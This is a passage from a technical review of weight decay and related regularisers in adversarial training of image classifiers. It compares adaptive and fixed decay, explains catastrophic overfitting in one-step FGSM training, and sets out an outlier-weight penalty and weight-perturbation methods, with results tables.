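| ResNet-18 | Adaptive | 58.46% | 24.98% | 12.9 |
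| ResNet-50 | Fixed, 0.00211 | 59.06% | 22.30% | 24.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Adaptive | 60.60% | 26.73% | 13.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | Fixed, 0.0005 | 60.15% | 22.53% | 51.3 |
| WRN-28-10 | Adaptive | 61.39% | 27.15% | 13.4 |

Adaptive decay improved both clean and robust accuracy in all three networks. It also raised robust accuracy on five other datasets, with gains ranging from 0.5 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, to 6.9 points on a set of flower photographs. Shrinking the weights of normalised layers leaves the network's function unchanged, so the smaller weight norms alone do not explain these gains.

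An experiment with wrong labels suggests that adaptive weight decay limits memorisation. Ghiasi and colleagues compared a fixed and an adaptive decay setting that both gave about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. When they trained with 20% of the labels corrupted, the network with adaptive decay was about four points more accurate.

### How well tuned was the fixed coefficient?

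Ghiasi and colleagues tuned the fixed baseline at least as much as the adaptive method. They chose its coefficient separately for each network from 17 values between 0.00005 and 0.005, and tried only nine values of c for the adaptive method. A different fixed value would probably not have closed the gap, even though the coefficient selected for WRN-28-10 was about a quarter of the one selected for the two ResNets. In another of their experiments on CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 22.4% with a coefficient of 0.00158, almost the same as with 0.0005.

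The length of training mattered more. Ghiasi and colleagues retuned the fixed coefficient for several training lengths and compared it with adaptive decay at a single value of c. The table gives the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack:

| Epochs | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, adaptive | CIFAR-100, fixed | CIFAR-100, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0% | 49.5% | 25.1% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 46.6% | 51.2% | 23.4% | 26.7% |
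| 200 | 45.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% | 26.4% |

The main comparison used 200 epochs, the training length at which fixed decay did worst. At 50 epochs, adaptive decay led by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. When each method used its best training length, adaptive decay led by 3.2 and 1.6 points. It was still better at every length, and its results depended much less on when training ended.

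The learning-rate schedule may also have lowered the baseline's score. Ghiasi and colleagues lowered the learning rate smoothly, and Rice and colleagues had found that smooth schedules gave lower peaks than sudden cuts. Pang and colleagues used sudden cuts and reached 52.2% on CIFAR-10 with a fixed coefficient of 0.0005, above all the adaptive results in the table. Their network was somewhat deeper and they did not hold out a tenth of the training images, so the comparison is approximate. Still, it suggests that fixed decay with a good training recipe can match adaptive decay with a less favourable one.

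### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

Training on FGSM examples takes much less compute than PGD training because each attack needs only one gradient. But it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses robustness to multi-step attacks while its accuracy against FGSM stays high.

Rice and colleagues point out that a PGD attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting immediately. Robust overfitting appears only on test images, under the same attack used in training. One-step training can suffer from either. With an FGSM step of 10/255, their CIFAR-10 network eventually collapsed. With a step of 7/255, the network did not collapse, but its robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

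Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a chosen label. An FGSM perturbation depends on the image's true label, so it can carry information about that label. They argue that the network learns to use this information through a separate pathway rather than to resist the perturbation.

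Some of Zhao and colleagues' results are hard to explain otherwise. After one ResNet-18 collapsed on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation budget of 16/255, it classified 39.4% of clean test images correctly but 47.4% of FGSM examples, so the attack raised its accuracy. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD was zero. The collapse did not occur when they added a loss term that discouraged perturbations from sharing a pattern within each class.

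They also found that collapsed networks contained a few weights far larger than the rest of their layer. To suppress these outliers, they added a penalty for each weight w in a convolutional layer:

|w − m| · exp(|w − m| / m − 10)

Here m is the average absolute weight in the layer, and the formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential factor is 0.007 for a weight that differs from m by 5m, and 7.4 for one that differs by 12m. The penalty therefore barely affects typical weights but rises steeply for extreme ones.

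Zhao and colleagues compared this penalty with two simpler methods, averaging over three runs of each. With a plain L2 penalty, training was unstable and the networks lost their robustness in the later stages. Clipping weights that were too large relative to their layer's average helped in part, but it slightly reduced robustness, and training could still collapse again at any time. With the outlier penalty, training stayed stable throughout.

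Weight decay may have failed because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, so a weight that is twelve times the average stays twelve times the average. It can still help one-step training when no collapse occurs. In Pang and colleagues' test of a 15-epoch fast FGSM recipe, raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.0% to 44.1%.

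### Perturbing the weights

Another approach is to train a network to withstand changes to its weights. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) does this for PGD training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) applies a similar idea to one-step training. Lin attributes catastrophic overfitting to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let a network fit the attacked images without becoming robust, and perturbs the weights during training to disrupt these shortcuts.

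Zhao and colleagues list results for this method, called LAP, next to their own. All the networks below are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and tested at 16/255, and the figures come from the best epoch. FGSM-MEP is a version of FGSM training that starts each attack from perturbations accumulated in earlier epochs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 54.7% | 12.6% |
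| FGSM with a random start and outlier penalty | 74.3% | 15.7% |
| LAP | 63.7% | 19.6% |
| FGSM-MEP | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| FGSM-MEP and outlier penalty | 65.3% | 22.5% |

Without the outlier penalty, the robust accuracy of both FGSM methods under AutoAttack later fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues argue that making all the weights robust limits how well a network can fit clean images. LAP did have lower clean accuracy than random-start FGSM with the outlier penalty, but it was more robust. The outlier penalty beat LAP on both measures only when combined with FGSM-MEP. The LAP figures come from its original paper, so differences in training setup may partly explain these results.

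In multi-step training, perturbing the weights does not remove the need to tune weight decay. Ghiasi and colleagues tested ASAM, an optimiser that searches near the current weights for a change that raises the loss and then uses the gradient from that point. On CIFAR-100 with WRN-28-10, ASAM gave these results after 100 epochs:

| Weight decay with ASAM | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
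|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.0005 | 58.1% | 22.6% |
| Fixed, retuned to 0.00281 | 62.2% | 26.4% |
| Adaptive | 63.9% | 29.5% |

Retuning the fixed coefficient raised robust accuracy by almost four points, and switching to adaptive decay added another three. So the coefficient that worked best with SGD over 200 epochs was a poor choice for ASAM, even with the same network and dataset. The gains also show that weight decay can still help when training already favours a flat loss surface.

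The comparison with AWP is less certain. On CIFAR-100 with WRN-32-10, Ghiasi and colleagues reported 29.7% for adaptive decay with ASAM and 25.2% for AWP. On CIFAR-10 with the same network, they reported 54.0% and 53.1%. They took the AWP results from another paper with its own training settings, and Wu and colleagues' original AWP experiments also reached 54.0% on CIFAR-10 in a large network. The small difference on CIFAR-10 therefore does not establish which method is better.

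### Larger networks, more data and other architectures

In Pang and colleagues' experiments, stronger weight decay helped a wider network about as much as a narrower one. Raising the coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.0005 improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points in WRN-34-10 and by 5.7 points in a network twice as wide. Both networks were trained on the same images, so the experiments do not show whether this holds when the training set grows with the network.

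More data may reduce the need for strong weight decay, because there is less overfitting to prevent. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 automatically labelled images to CIFAR-10 and no longer saw severe robust overfitting, although test robustness varied a lot from one epoch to the next. On ImageNet, where fixed decay did not lead to overfitting, Ghiasi and colleagues found that adaptive decay lost its advantage and performed comparably to fixed decay. Neither experiment varied the amount of data and the decay coefficient together, so the link is an inference.

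Different regularisers can also give similar results. Ghiasi and colleagues cite a WRN-28-10 network that reached 29.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 using TRADES, weight averaging over training and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Adaptive decay and ASAM reached 29.5%. Weight decay may therefore help less in a recipe that already uses several other regularisers than in a simple one.

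For CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues recommended SGD with momentum, batches of 128 images, a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005 and mild label smoothing. They warned that this recipe might not carry over to other datasets. It is also weak guidance for transformers or language models, because the experiments that varied weight decay used convolutional image classifiers.

The coefficients are not comparable across these settings. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, a coefficient of 0.0005 shrinks each weight by 0.005% per step. In the earlier AdamW example for language models, the shrinkage is only 0.003% per step, although the coefficient is 200 times larger.
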